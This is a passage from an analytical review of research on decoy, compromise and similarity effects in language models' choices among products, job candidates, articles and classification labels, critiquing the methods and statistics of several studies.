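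This reply doesn't show which of the two verdicts on pushing is correct. Unger trusts the verdict people reach when given the longer list of options, but as Wiegmann and Meyer point out, opponents of utilitarianism can answer that the longer list distorts people's judgment.

Dana's dilemma has a structure similar to Horton's. When a model can only disclose her seizure or stay silent, disclosing it may be justified because it is the only way to keep her off the roof. Once the model can also state the restriction without giving a reason, disclosing the seizure exposes her secret needlessly, so a sensible model might stop doing it. The model might still think disclosure is better than leaving her in danger, but its choice among the three options would not show that.

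## Language models choosing between products

Early decoy tests on language models copied the simplest consumer experiments, which describe each product only by a price and a quality rating. Decoys affect people most in this format, so models should also be most likely to show the effect there. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested eight models released between 2020 and 2023. Newer models have since surpassed all eight, so the results show how a decoy can affect a language model but are weak evidence about current models.

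A typical prompt lists some phone brands and asks the model which one it would choose. One phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and the other costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Other prompts offer frying pans, cars or real estate. The decoy costs 25% or 50% more than the target, has a quality rating 10 to 20 points lower, or both. Itzhak and colleagues worded the question for each product in four ways and listed the options in every possible order, which gave 432 prompts without a decoy and 5,184 with one.

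### What the bias score measures

Their bias score is the share of prompts in which the model chooses the target when there is a decoy, minus the share when there isn't:

$$\text{bias score} = \frac{\text{target choices with a decoy}}{\text{prompts with a decoy}} - \frac{\text{target choices without a decoy}}{\text{prompts without a decoy}}.$$

A model that chose the target in 70% of prompts without a decoy and 90% with one would score 0.20. Each model gets one score for expensive targets and another for cheap ones.

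A clearly positive score means a longer list made an existing option more popular, which violates regularity. But a negative score doesn't rule out a decoy effect, because the target can lose some choices to the decoy and still gain relative to its competitor.

A model that ignores the products and picks at random scores about −0.17 rather than zero, because it chooses the target a third of the time from a list of three and half the time from a pair (1/3 − 1/2). A model that always picks the last option gets the same score, because the target is last in a third of the three-option orders and half of the two-option ones. Learning never to pick the decoy could by itself raise either model's score to zero.

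### Does instruction tuning cause the effect?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further on examples of instructions with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. Itzhak and colleagues compared base models with tuned versions from the same family:

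| Model | Training | Score, expensive target | Score, cheap target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | Base | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Base | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | Base | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.24 | −0.03 |

They conclude that tuning introduces human-like biases or amplifies existing ones. Two comparisons support this well. With an expensive target, the score rose from 0.03 for Mistral to 0.24 for Mistral-Instruct. With a cheap target, it rose from −0.15 for T5 to 0.20 for Flan-T5. Their conclusion is plausible because people write many of the answers used for tuning, and a model could pick up the way those people choose. It also fits Simonson's explanation, since training on people's ratings could teach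 a model to prefer choices that are easy to defend.

Five of the table's eight scores for tuned models are below zero. Even for Mistral-Instruct, which scored 0.24 on average across products, the effect was significant for only some products.

DaVinci makes a poor baseline because it chose the last option almost every time, whatever the products were. That alone would produce its scores of −0.15 and −0.17. DaVinci-003 scored 0.13 higher than DaVinci when the target was expensive and 0.25 higher when it was cheap. Learning to read the list and avoid the decoy could explain all of the 0.13 difference and much of the 0.25 difference.

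Flan-T5, by contrast, chose the more expensive product in nearly every pair, so adding a decoy could not make it choose that product more often. The score could only stay at zero or fall. It fell to −0.18 because the model sometimes switched to a decoy that cost even more. Flan-T5 seems to have treated a high price as attractive in itself.

This also makes its bias score of 0.20 with a cheap target harder to interpret. The cheap product's share presumably rose from near zero to about 20%. The decoy may have made the cheap product look better, but more erratic answers to a longer list would also raise a share that started near zero. The share of choices going to the decoy would help separate these explanations, but the bias score doesn't include it.

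Itzhak and colleagues also measured the two kinds of model differently. The tuned models wrote out their choice, such as "Brand 2", with greedy decoding. The base models tended to continue the prompt with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead. To correct for a model's general tendency to favor a label, they measured each answer's probability relative to its probability after the single word "Answer:". They applied the same correction to some tuned models and got similar results, so the method probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two kinds of model. But nobody knows what the base models would have chosen if they had written out their answers.

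A later experiment separates the effect of tuning from the effect of the base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two base models, T5 and OLMo, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated the tuning three times with different random seeds and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar scores than models tuned on the same data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main source of bias.

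The grouping was loose. Sorting the models by base scored 0.10 and sorting them by instruction data scored 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfectly separate groups. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern. Tuning lowered some of OLMo's biases. Two of the 32 biases came from the 2023 study, but neither was the decoy effect, so the experiment bears on decoys only indirectly.

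Tuning may therefore make a decoy effect possible without teaching the bias. A decoy works by changing how a chooser compares the options, and DaVinci hardly compared them. Once a model uses the prices and ratings to answer, tendencies it learned from ordinary text can affect its choice. If so, a more capable model could show a larger decoy effect than a less capable one, at least until it values the options well enough that a decoy no longer matters.

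### GPT-4 and the expensive option

GPT-4, the most capable model in the 2023 study, showed the largest decoy effect. It sometimes declined to choose when given the question alone, so Itzhak and colleagues put an unrelated example first, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. In this format, GPT-4 scored 0.38 with an expensive target and 0.05 with a cheap one, and only the first was statistically significant. DaVinci-003 scored 0.00 and 0.03 in the same format. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's base model, so this result can't show whether tuning caused the effect.

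A rise of 38 percentage points is large. It implies a log-odds shift of at least 1.6, whatever the starting share, compared with a maximum of 1.08 in Simonson's main experiment with beers and cars. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because Simonson counted people, whereas Itzhak and colleagues counted one model's answers to many similar prompts. Greedy decoding can also hide or exaggerate a small change in a model's preferences. If a decoy raised the probability of choosing the $350 phone from 45% to 55%, the model would switch from always choosing the cheaper phone to always choosing the $350 one. The score of 0.38 shows that GPT-4's answer changed in many prompts, but it does not measure how strongly the model's preference changed in any of them.

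The gap between expensive and cheap targets resembles one found in people. In Heath and Chatterjee's meta-analysis, decoys violated regularity only when they favored the higher-quality brand, which in these prompts is the expensive one. Mistral-Instruct shows the same gap, with 0.24 for expensive targets and −0.03 for cheap ones. DaVinci-003 and Flan-T5 show the opposite gap, so the pattern isn't general among models. The direction of the gap may depend on which product a model already prefers. If GPT-4 usually chose the cheaper product from a pair, a decoy had more room to raise the expensive product's share than the cheap one's.

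When DaVinci-003 chose between two properties, decoys for the cheaper one worked better as the price gap between the properties widened. This fits the loss-aversion explanation, in which the competitor is less attractive because it costs much more than the decoy. But the cheaper property's own price rose along with the gap, so the experiment can't show whether the gap or that price was responsible.

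The effect also depended on the prompt's format. In a real estate test, adding unrelated examples to the prompt steadily lowered Mistral-Instruct's decoy scores. The examples contained no information about property, so a model that compared price and quality consistently should have had similar scores with and without them.

### All four effects in GPT models

In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models for the similarity, decoy, compromise and repulsion effects. The models consistently showed all four, though the pattern differed somewhat from that in humans.

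The same models showed both a decoy effect and its opposite, which is possible if the two effects occur with different decoys. For instance, a slightly worse version of a product might make people notice the original's advantages, while a similar product with an obvious flaw might put them off both. Xie and colleagues describe "context effect maps", which presumably chart how the result changes with the position of the added option. If so, a test could give a positive, negative or zero result depending on where the decoy is placed, and a single average would hide this variation.

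The published abstract gives no effect sizes and doesn't name the models, so it is weak evidence of how much decoys matter. The models also responded to prompts about choice probabilities. If they stated these probabilities in words, the stated values might not match how often the models would choose each option.

Xie and colleagues also asked the models for suggestions and for lists of pros and cons, reasoning that most users want advice rather than a decision. The added options affected these responses too. A list of pros and cons could pass the effect on to the user even if the model names no preferred product, because the list determines which comparisons the user sees.

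### Simulated shoppers

Researchers can get around a model's familiarity with the textbook examples by writing new ones. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which tested digital twins, language models set up to answer as particular people would. Each twin received one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers then asked both the people and their twins new questions.

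In the study of product choice, 501 people and their 501 twins each made three imaginary purchases. One purchase offered two products, and the other two each included a third product, meant to produce a decoy effect in one case and a compromise effect in the other. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, described in text by price and quality. Peng and colleagues had just written these materials, so no model could have seen them in training, although the training data could still have covered decoys in general.

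The table gives regression coefficients for choosing the target instead of any other option. Because of how the researchers coded the lists, the change in log-odds between the two-product and three-product lists is twice the coefficient.

| Effect | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

People showed a modest decoy effect, but the twins did not. The 95% interval for the twins' coefficient, roughly −0.51 to 0.03, excludes the human estimate, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Neither group showed the expected compromise effect. In an exploratory analysis, people who took longer to answer did show one, which suggests that some of the others hadn't noticed which product was in the middle.

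Even before a third product was added, the twins' odds of choosing the target were about 17 times as high as people's. Where a person had an even chance of choosing the target, a twin's chance would be about 94%. The twins' apparent avoidance of the target when a third product was added, especially in the compromise test, may reflect this high starting point.

A share that high leaves little room for a rise, as with Flan-T5, and a few choices of the added product can produce a large negative result. Suppose that 94% of twins choose the target from a pair and 6% choose the competitor. If a decoy then takes three percentage points from the target, the log-odds of choosing the target instead of anything else fall by 0.44. That is nearly the whole drop in the decoy test, even though the odds of choosing the target over the competitor hardly change. To produce the larger drop in the compromise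 test, the extreme product would have to take about ten points, which is quite possible because nothing else on the list dominates it. The twins' results count against a decoy effect that violates regularity, but they don't show that the added products pushed the twins toward the competitor.

A twin's answer is also the model's prediction about someone else. A model that would pick the cheaper printer might still predict that its human counterpart would buy the better one. But the personal details made little difference to accuracy. Across all 19 studies in the project, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model without any information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The twins' choices may therefore be close to the model's defaults.

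In the product study, the twins correctly predicted 58% of people's choices from pairs, 59% from lists with a decoy and 55% from lists with an extreme option. These rates are better than random guessing, but they are weak evidence that the twins captured individual people's preferences. The twins chose the target so often that their accuracy depended mostly on how many people chose it too.

Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the ways twins misrepresent people. A twin that ignores decoys would fit that description, but so would one that prefers the target so strongly that no decoy could change its choice. A researcher could tell the two apart only by adjusting the prices until the twin was nearly indifferent between the two original products.

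### How old the tested models are

The GPT-4 version in the 2023 study dates from March of that year, and the GPT-3 and T5 base models date from 2020. *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision Making* (2026) is more recent but used GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. It reports a significant decoy effect among five biases. The study tested only one model and appeared in a journal for high-school researchers, so it adds little to the earlier evidence.

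*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which models how sellers and platforms could exploit the biases of AI shoppers, still cites the 2023 study as evidence that tuned models are susceptible to decoys. It describes the finding as consistent with shifts of 20–30% in human choices. This overstates the evidence, because the scores for tuned models ranged from −0.18 to 0.38, and the average gain in Huber's original experiment was about nine points.

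Most newer product experiments were designed to study other questions. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave shopping agents some lists of three products, but mainly to check its results from pairs of products about prices, ratings and nudges. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tests the effect of adding options on a recent system, but in classification rather than shopping.

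*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) comes closest to a modern product test. In its 140,000 trials, a model reads about a buyer's situation, such as whether the buyer wants to replace an old product or upgrade it, and then chooses between a standard and a premium version of a product. Every choice is between two options, so the trials can't show a decoy or compromise effect. But each product comes in five versions that rise in price and quality, and each pair consists of neighboring versions. Adding the next version up to a pair would be enough to test for a compromise effect, because the premium option would become the middle one.

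## Language models choosing between job candidates

In the product tests, some models strongly preferred one product before anyone added a decoy, so the decoy could have little effect. A hiring task can in principle avoid this problem, because an experimenter can give two candidates mirror-image qualifications and tell the model that both qualifications matter equally. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested two OpenAI models this way, GPT-3.5 Instruct and a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which are both now several generations old.

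The model is prompted to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and hire one person. For a nurse, the two qualifications are years of experience in clinical decision-making and in patient care. Developers, welders and house cleaners also have two kinds of experience, with the same numbers of years as for the nurse. For mechanical engineers and social psychologists, one of the qualifications is a degree.

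| Candidate | Nurse: clinical decisions | Nurse: patient care | Engineer: degree | Engineer: computer-aided design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years | PhD | 3 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years | Bachelor's | 6 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years | Master's | 2 years |

The decoy nurse has one year less of each kind of experience than the target, but two more years of patient care than the competitor. The target and the competitor each have 9 years in total, and the decoy has 7. As with Dana's scores, the decoy would give a recruiter who compared only the totals no reason to prefer the target or the competitor.

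### Six orders and a one-letter answer

The model answers with a single letter, so a bias toward a letter or position could easily distort the result. Valkanova and Yordanov therefore ran each job with the three candidates in all six orders and averaged the results. For GPT-3.5, they calculated each candidate's chance of being chosen from the model's next-token probabilities, adding the probabilities of variants such as "A" with and without a space before it. They could not get these probabilities for GPT-4 Turbo, so they sampled 100 answers for each order, or 600 in total.

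Like Itzhak and colleagues, they measured how much the target's share rose when they added the decoy to the list, so a positive result violates regularity. The result was positive for GPT-3.5 in all six jobs and for GPT-4 in five. In the sixth, mechanical engineer, the decoy made no significant difference to GPT-4's choices. The average effect was larger for GPT-4. (The paper plots the effect for each job but doesn't give the numbers.)

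These averages combine very different results, because in many orders GPT-4 chose the target almost always or almost never. In the nurse test with the order decoy, competitor, target, its probability of choosing the target went from near zero without the decoy to nearly one with it. That change alone would raise the six-order average by about 17 percentage points. The significance tests also treat the 600 answers as independent, although they come from only six versions of one prompt. A low p-value is therefore good evidence that the change would recur with those six prompts, but weak evidence that it would recur with different wording.

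With only two candidates, whose qualifications mirrored each other, the models mostly split their choices nearly evenly, but a few of the target's average shares were not close to 50%. Valkanova and Yordanov suggest that the order of the two qualifications within each description may have mattered, since they didn't vary it. The models may also have given more weight to one qualification than the other, regardless of the prompt. Changing the order of the candidates can't correct for either effect.

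Newer models still have order biases in hiring. *Can AI Judge You?* reports that all four models in its 2026 audit picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) also found a "centrality bias", a pull toward the middle of the list. A list of two has no middle, so this bias could first appear when a researcher adds a decoy. Testing every order puts each candidate in the middle equally often.

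### Moving the third candidate

Valkanova and Yordanov then gave the third candidate every combination of experience, from one to eight years, and degree, from a certificate to a postdoc. When the third candidate was better than the target or the competitor, they stated in the prompt that this person lacked the work permit the job required. Such an attractive but unavailable option is called a phantom decoy.

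The table gives an example of each position for the nurse, with the general pattern across jobs.

| Third candidate (clinical / care) | Position | Target's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 5 | Worse than the target only | Rises |
| 5 / 2 | Worse than the competitor only | Falls |
| 2 / 2 | Worse than both | Changes little |
| 4 / 7, no permit | Better than the target only | Tends to rise, but less consistently |
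| 1 / 8 | More extreme than the target | Rises, mainly with GPT-4 |
| 4 / 5 | Between the target and the competitor | Falls markedly |

The candidate who is worse than both others is a control, like the one in Wedell's gambles. Adding this candidate lengthens the list and introduces the letter C, just as adding a decoy does, but has little effect. So the longer list can't explain the decoy effect. That effect depends on which of the two original candidates the third is worse than.

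The position of the decoy also matters for the mechanical engineer. GPT-4 chose the target significantly more often when the decoy had a PhD like the target, instead of a master's degree. In both jobs with degrees, the effect was strongest when the target and the decoy had the same degree. This may be because a shared degree leaves only the years to compare, which should make it easier to see that the target is better. The results for nurses don't fit that explanation, because the decoy nurse worked best when she had less of both kinds of experience than the target, rather than matching the target on one. The engineer's map also has 40 combinations of degree and experience, so a few could show a gain by chance. The success with the PhD decoy is therefore weaker evidence than the failure of the decoy that Valkanova and Yordanov had chosen in advance.

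The compromise effect appears when the third nurse has one year of clinical decision-making and eight of patient care. Her total is also nine years, so neither of the others dominates her, and the target is now in the middle. GPT-4 chose the target more often as a result, while the evidence for GPT-3.5 was weaker. The target and the competitor each have a three-year gap between their two kinds of experience, so a general preference for balanced candidates can't explain this.

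The nurse with four and five years, however, is a compromise option, so the choices she takes from the target are not evidence of a compromise effect.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the nurse experiment on a current model, and the closest recent results differ from it. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, asked five models to pick the best of several images made from the same text. They added a worse image, which the model had ranked below the two leading images, and repeated this with up to fifty different worse images. In 34% to 46% of cases, the winner depended on which worse image they added. When they added fifty near-identical copies of a single worse image, the figure was 9% to 18%.

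A third option that is worse than both leading options can therefore change a newer model's choice, although it had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is a kind of instability rather than a decoy effect, because neither leading image was a target and so there was no prediction about which would gain. Any one worse image also changed the winner about as often as a plain grey square did. The percentages are high because the model had fifty chances to change its choice.

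*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* tested a newer system on text classification and found a similarity effect instead of a decoy effect. The hiring results therefore may not hold for current models.

### The decoy's gender

In another experiment, Valkanova and Yordanov used "his" and "her" to give the target and competitor opposite genders, and varied the gender of the decoy. With GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target more when it shared the target's gender. Valkanova and Yordanov write that the decoy worked only in that case, but they also report that male targets almost always gained, whatever the decoy's gender. In two of the six jobs, a male decoy made the model less likely to choose a female target.

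GPT-4 showed no such difference on average. The decoy's gender seemed to matter in three of the six jobs, but nobody had predicted this, and a pattern in so few jobs could easily be chance.

Newer models may also treat gender differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of résumés and found that hiring bias had reversed between model generations. Models that favored names typical of white applicants also tended to favor male names. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favored women in applications to Japanese companies. If decoys still help one gender more than the other, they may now help women more.

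### Warning the model

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried warning the models with a long passage that defined the decoy effect and gave an example with three interpreters. The passage advised the model to settle on its criteria first, compare candidates in pairs, ignore any candidate who is worse than another on every qualification, and take its time.

The warning didn't reliably reduce the effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, but slightly increased it for other jobs. The test compared only six jobs per model, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Describing the recruiter's role in four ways, from a short sentence to a paragraph about fairness, made no detectable difference.

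A model that must answer with one letter can't follow much of this advice, because it has no room to write out its comparisons. The warning might work better on a model that reasons before it answers, but Valkanova and Yordanov didn't test this. Evidence on other biases gives little reason to expect that reasoning alone would help. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions designed to trigger six biases, though not the decoy effect. Models that reasoned first were no less biased than similar models that didn't, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. However, GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens of reasoning even when Kraishan allowed thousands, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of long deliberation.

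A more specific instruction may work better than a general warning. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring, one of the biases Kraishan tested, on all five questions that measured it. With so few questions, the result fell just short of statistical significance. By contrast, in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, all five models still favored women after the prompt told them to disregard names and gender.

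Another remedy is to show the model only two options at a time. Chang and colleagues had their models compare images in pairs, in both orders, and combined the answers with a fixed rule. The gap between results with fifty different worse images and with fifty copies of one then shrank from 22–31 percentage points to 1.4 or less. This procedure enforces the pairwise comparison that the warning only advised GPT-4 to make. However, it also prevents the model from learning anything legitimate from the full list. In Dana's case, the model would lose any hint about the firm's rules that the option of forwarding her full file might give.

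### How people rate job candidates

Decoys can also influence people's hiring choices, although the effect depends on who the candidates are. In *Social Decoys*, Chang and Cikara (2018) ran seven experiments in which 6,312 people imagined hiring a consultant. One candidate was warm but less competent, and the other was competent but less warm, with their scores shown as hearts and stars. Some people also saw a third candidate, who was either a decoy that was worse than one of the original two on both qualities or a more extreme version of one of them.

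People rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire each candidate. The table shows each original candidate's average rating alone and with the third candidate meant to help them.

| Experiment | Candidate | No third candidate | With decoy | With extreme candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Warm | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.07 |
| Men | Competent | 5.67 | 5.90 | 5.91 |
| Men, repeated | Warm | 5.24 | 5.53 | 5.60 |
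| Men, repeated | Competent | 5.78 | 5.89 | 5.79 |
| Women | Warm | 5.46 | 5.52 | 5.38 |
| Women | Competent | 5.72 | 5.98 | 5.92 |
| Men, competence stressed | Warm | 4.62 | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| Men, competence stressed | Competent | 6.11 | 6.15 | 5.91 |
| Men, warmth stressed | Warm | 5.92 | 6.15 | 5.87 |
| Men, warmth stressed | Competent | 4.38 | 4.39 | 5.01 |

When the candidates were men, decoys and extreme candidates helped the warm candidate but not the competent one. When Chang and Cikara told people that the company cared most about warmth, the pattern partly reversed. The competent man gained 0.63 points from an extreme candidate but nothing from a decoy.

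Chang and Cikara attribute this to attention. People hiring a consultant already think about competence, so adding another competent candidate changes little, but adding another warm one draws their attention to warmth. To test this without a third candidate, they showed people the two candidates' scores over 30 rounds. The competent candidate led by 0.91 points when 80% of the rounds showed competence scores, and by 0.46 when half did. Showing warmth scores in 80% of the rounds didn't narrow the lead any further.

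Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, because the candidate who failed to gain usually had a high rating already and so had less room to rise. Both explanations lead to a similar prediction for Dana's dilemma. If a model already leans toward privacy, the group message (a decoy for disclosing) should change its choices more than the false assurance (a decoy for withholding).

Among women, neither kind of third candidate significantly raised the rating of the candidate it was meant to help. Adding an extremely competent woman lowered the warm woman's rating from 5.46 to 5.04. When a competent woman competed with a warm man, adding an extremely competent woman lowered the man's rating from 5.19 to 4.71, but adding an extremely competent man had no significant effect. Decoys also worked better on GPT-3.5 when they matched the target's gender, although those decoys were dominated candidates,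 not extreme ones.

The human and model effects can't be compared in size, because Chang and Cikara's participants rated candidates separately instead of choosing one. A person can raise one rating without lowering another, so regularity doesn't apply. Valkanova and Yordanov also cite a 1999 experiment by Slaughter, Sinar and Highhouse, in which a decoy affected people's hiring choices even though they watched the candidates on video and saw no numbers. So decoys may work in hiring even when the candidates' qualities are harder to compare than years of experience.

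### Rating medical information

*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) also used ratings. About 540 people and nine language models judged the credibility of articles about COVID-19, some of which were misinformation. In one condition, a misleading article appeared with a decoy, an article that was more blatantly false. In the control condition, a random article replaced the decoy.

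Larger and newer models were better at telling credible articles from misinformation, but they were also more likely to rate a misleading article higher when a blatantly false one was present. People showed this effect too, but on fewer topics and in fewer conditions. The comparison probably covers fewer than nine models, because the published averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku repeat those for Llama 3 70B, presumably by mistake.

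A higher rating doesn't necessarily indicate a decoy effect, because an article can seem more credible next to a worse one, and any other article on the list might benefit in the same way. A decoy effect would require the misleading article's rating to rise relative to a competing article's. Still, the results suggest that a model can become better at a task and remain sensitive to the other items on the list.

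### From equal qualifications to conflicting values

The nurse prompt resembles a value dilemma more closely than the product tests do. Each candidate is better on one of two conflicting criteria, and the prompt describes both as equally important. In Dana's dilemma, a researcher could likewise tell the model to give equal weight to her privacy and the supervisor's need for information. But researchers usually use a value dilemma to find out how the model weighs the two, and the instruction would interfere with that.

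The nurse's two qualifications are also both measured in years, so a model can add three and six, calculate that the candidates are tied, and pick either without wronging anyone. Privacy and safety have no common unit, and disclosing Dana's seizure breaks a confidence. Developers also train models on how to handle private information, which could give a model a firm preference that a decoy can't change.

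Unavailable options might work differently too. Suppose the prompt includes the option of telling the supervisor with Dana's consent, but rules it out because she can't be reached. Disclosing with consent would give the supervisor the same information as disclosing without it, and would be better for Dana's privacy. This option is like a stronger nurse without a work permit, so including it might make the model more likely to disclose. But it also draws attention to Dana's lack of consent, which is a good reason to withhold, whereas one nurse's missing permit is no reason to reject another nurse.

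## Irrelevant options in text classification and investment choices

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026) tested a much newer system than the hiring experiments did and measured small changes more precisely. The system, Jev, is a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns only a probability for each option. Tang and Zheng (2026) report in *Typed Decision Models* that Jev's developer, TypeSafe, has not published the model's architecture but says it is not a large language model. Results for Jev may therefore not apply to chatbots.

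The researchers asked Jev to classify 2,500 texts from three datasets: customers' questions to a bank, general requests to an assistant, and news stories. For each text, they found the wrong label that Jev rated highest (the "rival"). If a bank customer writes "My new card still hasn't come", for instance, the correct label might be "card arrival" and the rival "card delivery estimate". The researchers then compared Jev's probabilities when the list contained only the correct label and the rival with its probabilities when the list also contained a third label.

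The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and made 299,463 calls to Jev, which cost $6.79 in total. They measured shifts only on the 647 texts where the correct label and the rival each had a probability of at least 5%. The table shows the results for the bank and assistant datasets. A positive average shift means the odds moved toward the correct label when the added label came last.

| Added label | Size of shift, ignoring direction (bank / assistant) | Average shift | Added label's own share (bank) |
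|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 / 0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Random, from the same dataset | 0.20 / 0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 / 0.26 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.32 / 0.24 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.52 / 0.43 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

### Separating a real shift from noise

Jev gives slightly different probabilities when it receives the same request twice, so the log-odds would change a little even if the third label had no effect. Averaging the changes over many texts would remove this noise, but it would also hide real shifts that go one way for some texts and the other way for others. Squaring the changes first prevents them from canceling out, but then the noise adds to the total. The researchers therefore measured every list twice and subtracted the noise:

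$$y = (\Delta L)^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}.$$

Here ΔL is the measured log-odds shift, n₂ is the difference between two identical measurements with two labels, and n₃ is the same difference with three. Suppose each measurement is the true log-odds plus an independent random error. Then (ΔL)² is, on average, the true shift squared plus the variances of the two-label and three-label errors. Since n₂ and n₃ each contain two errors of the same kind, n₂²/2 and n₃²/2 average to those two variances, and subtracting them from (ΔL)² leaves the true shift squared on average. The researchers averaged y over all the texts and took the square root to get the sizes in the table.

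The correction matters because noise alone would have produced apparent shifts of 0.15 to 0.17, nearly as large as the smaller real shifts. Without the correction, a true shift of 0.20 would have looked like about 0.26. With it, every kind of added label still shifted the odds, by 0.20 to 0.52, which means multiplying or dividing them by about 1.2 to 1.7. Even an unrelated news topic, which got almost none of the probability, had an effect.

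These shifts rarely changed Jev's answer. On all the bank texts, including those with a clear winner, adding any label except the paraphrase changed the top choice in 5–6% of cases, compared with 1% for an identical repeat. Accuracy stayed between 85% and 86%.

### Similar labels and paraphrases

A label similar to the rival moved the odds toward the correct label by 0.10 on average. This is a similarity effect, since a decoy effect would have moved the odds toward the rival. A label similar to the correct one had no detectable effect when it came last. When it came first, it moved the odds toward the correct label by 0.10, and a label similar to the rival moved them in the same direction by 0.18. A decoy effect would explain only the first of these two shifts, so Jev may just have become more confident in the right answer.

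The study calls the added labels decoys, but none was designed to be dominated by only one of the original labels. Labels are judged by how well they fit the text, and the added label usually fit worse than both originals. The results count against the idea that adding an option generally makes similar options more likely to be chosen, but they don't show how Jev would respond to a true decoy.

The paraphrase test compares two predictions about near-copies. Under Luce's rule, a perfect copy of the rival is as strong as the rival and takes probability from both original labels. Elimination by aspects, a theory by the psychologist Amos Tversky, predicts that the copy takes probability only from the rival, because it has no advantage over the correct label that the rival lacks. The table applies both predictions to Jev's average probabilities.

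| | Correct label | Rival | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | |
| Predicted by Luce's rule | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The correct label kept nearly all of its probability, as Tversky's theory predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability it shared with the rival, not half. Some paraphrases may have been worse descriptions, although a quarter of them scored higher than the original wording.

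Jev doesn't divide probability evenly between identical copies either. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three decision models lists of five identical copies of a correct option, rotated so that each copy appeared in every position. Jev's most and least probable copies differed by 17 to 26 percentage points on average. For Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, the gap was 37 to 79 points, and both usually favored the first copy. Position may therefore explain part of the uneven split in the paraphrase test, where the paraphrase came last.

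### Longer lists

The shifts grew as the researchers added more labels. With labels from unrelated subjects, the typical shift was 0.26 for a list of four, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255, the most that Jev accepts. A shift of 1.02 would change a probability of 70% to about 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. On average, the longest lists moved the odds toward the rival, and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. With labels from the same dataset, the shifts were smaller and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

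Longer lists had the opposite effect on Laya, a small open model that also returns a probability for each option. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) found that the log-odds of the correct option over a fixed rival rose by 0.24 to 2.07 each time the list doubled. They measured Laya's internal scores before the model scales them into probabilities, so the size of the effect can't be compared with Jev's. They also didn't control how similar the added options were to the rival, which could explain why the two models' results went in opposite directions.

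Khan and colleagues then checked how well Laya's answers to two-option questions predicted its answers to longer ones. They predicted a correct answer on a longer list if the right option beat each of the others in a pair. This predicted accuracy on lists of 12 and 24 options to within 4.7 percentage points. But when they multiplied out the odds from the pairs, the resulting probabilities for the right option were off by 9 to 23 points on average. If the same were true of value dilemmas, two-action tests could predict fairly well which action a model would choose from a longer list, but not how often.

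### Scoring options separately or together

Two comparison systems suggest why Jev's odds depend on the list. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then divides each score by the total, as in Luce's rule, so it should satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Adding one label changed its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. The other system used Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a language model that processes the whole list before assigning probabilities, so every option can affect how it scores the others. Its log-odds changed by 0.70 to 1.10.

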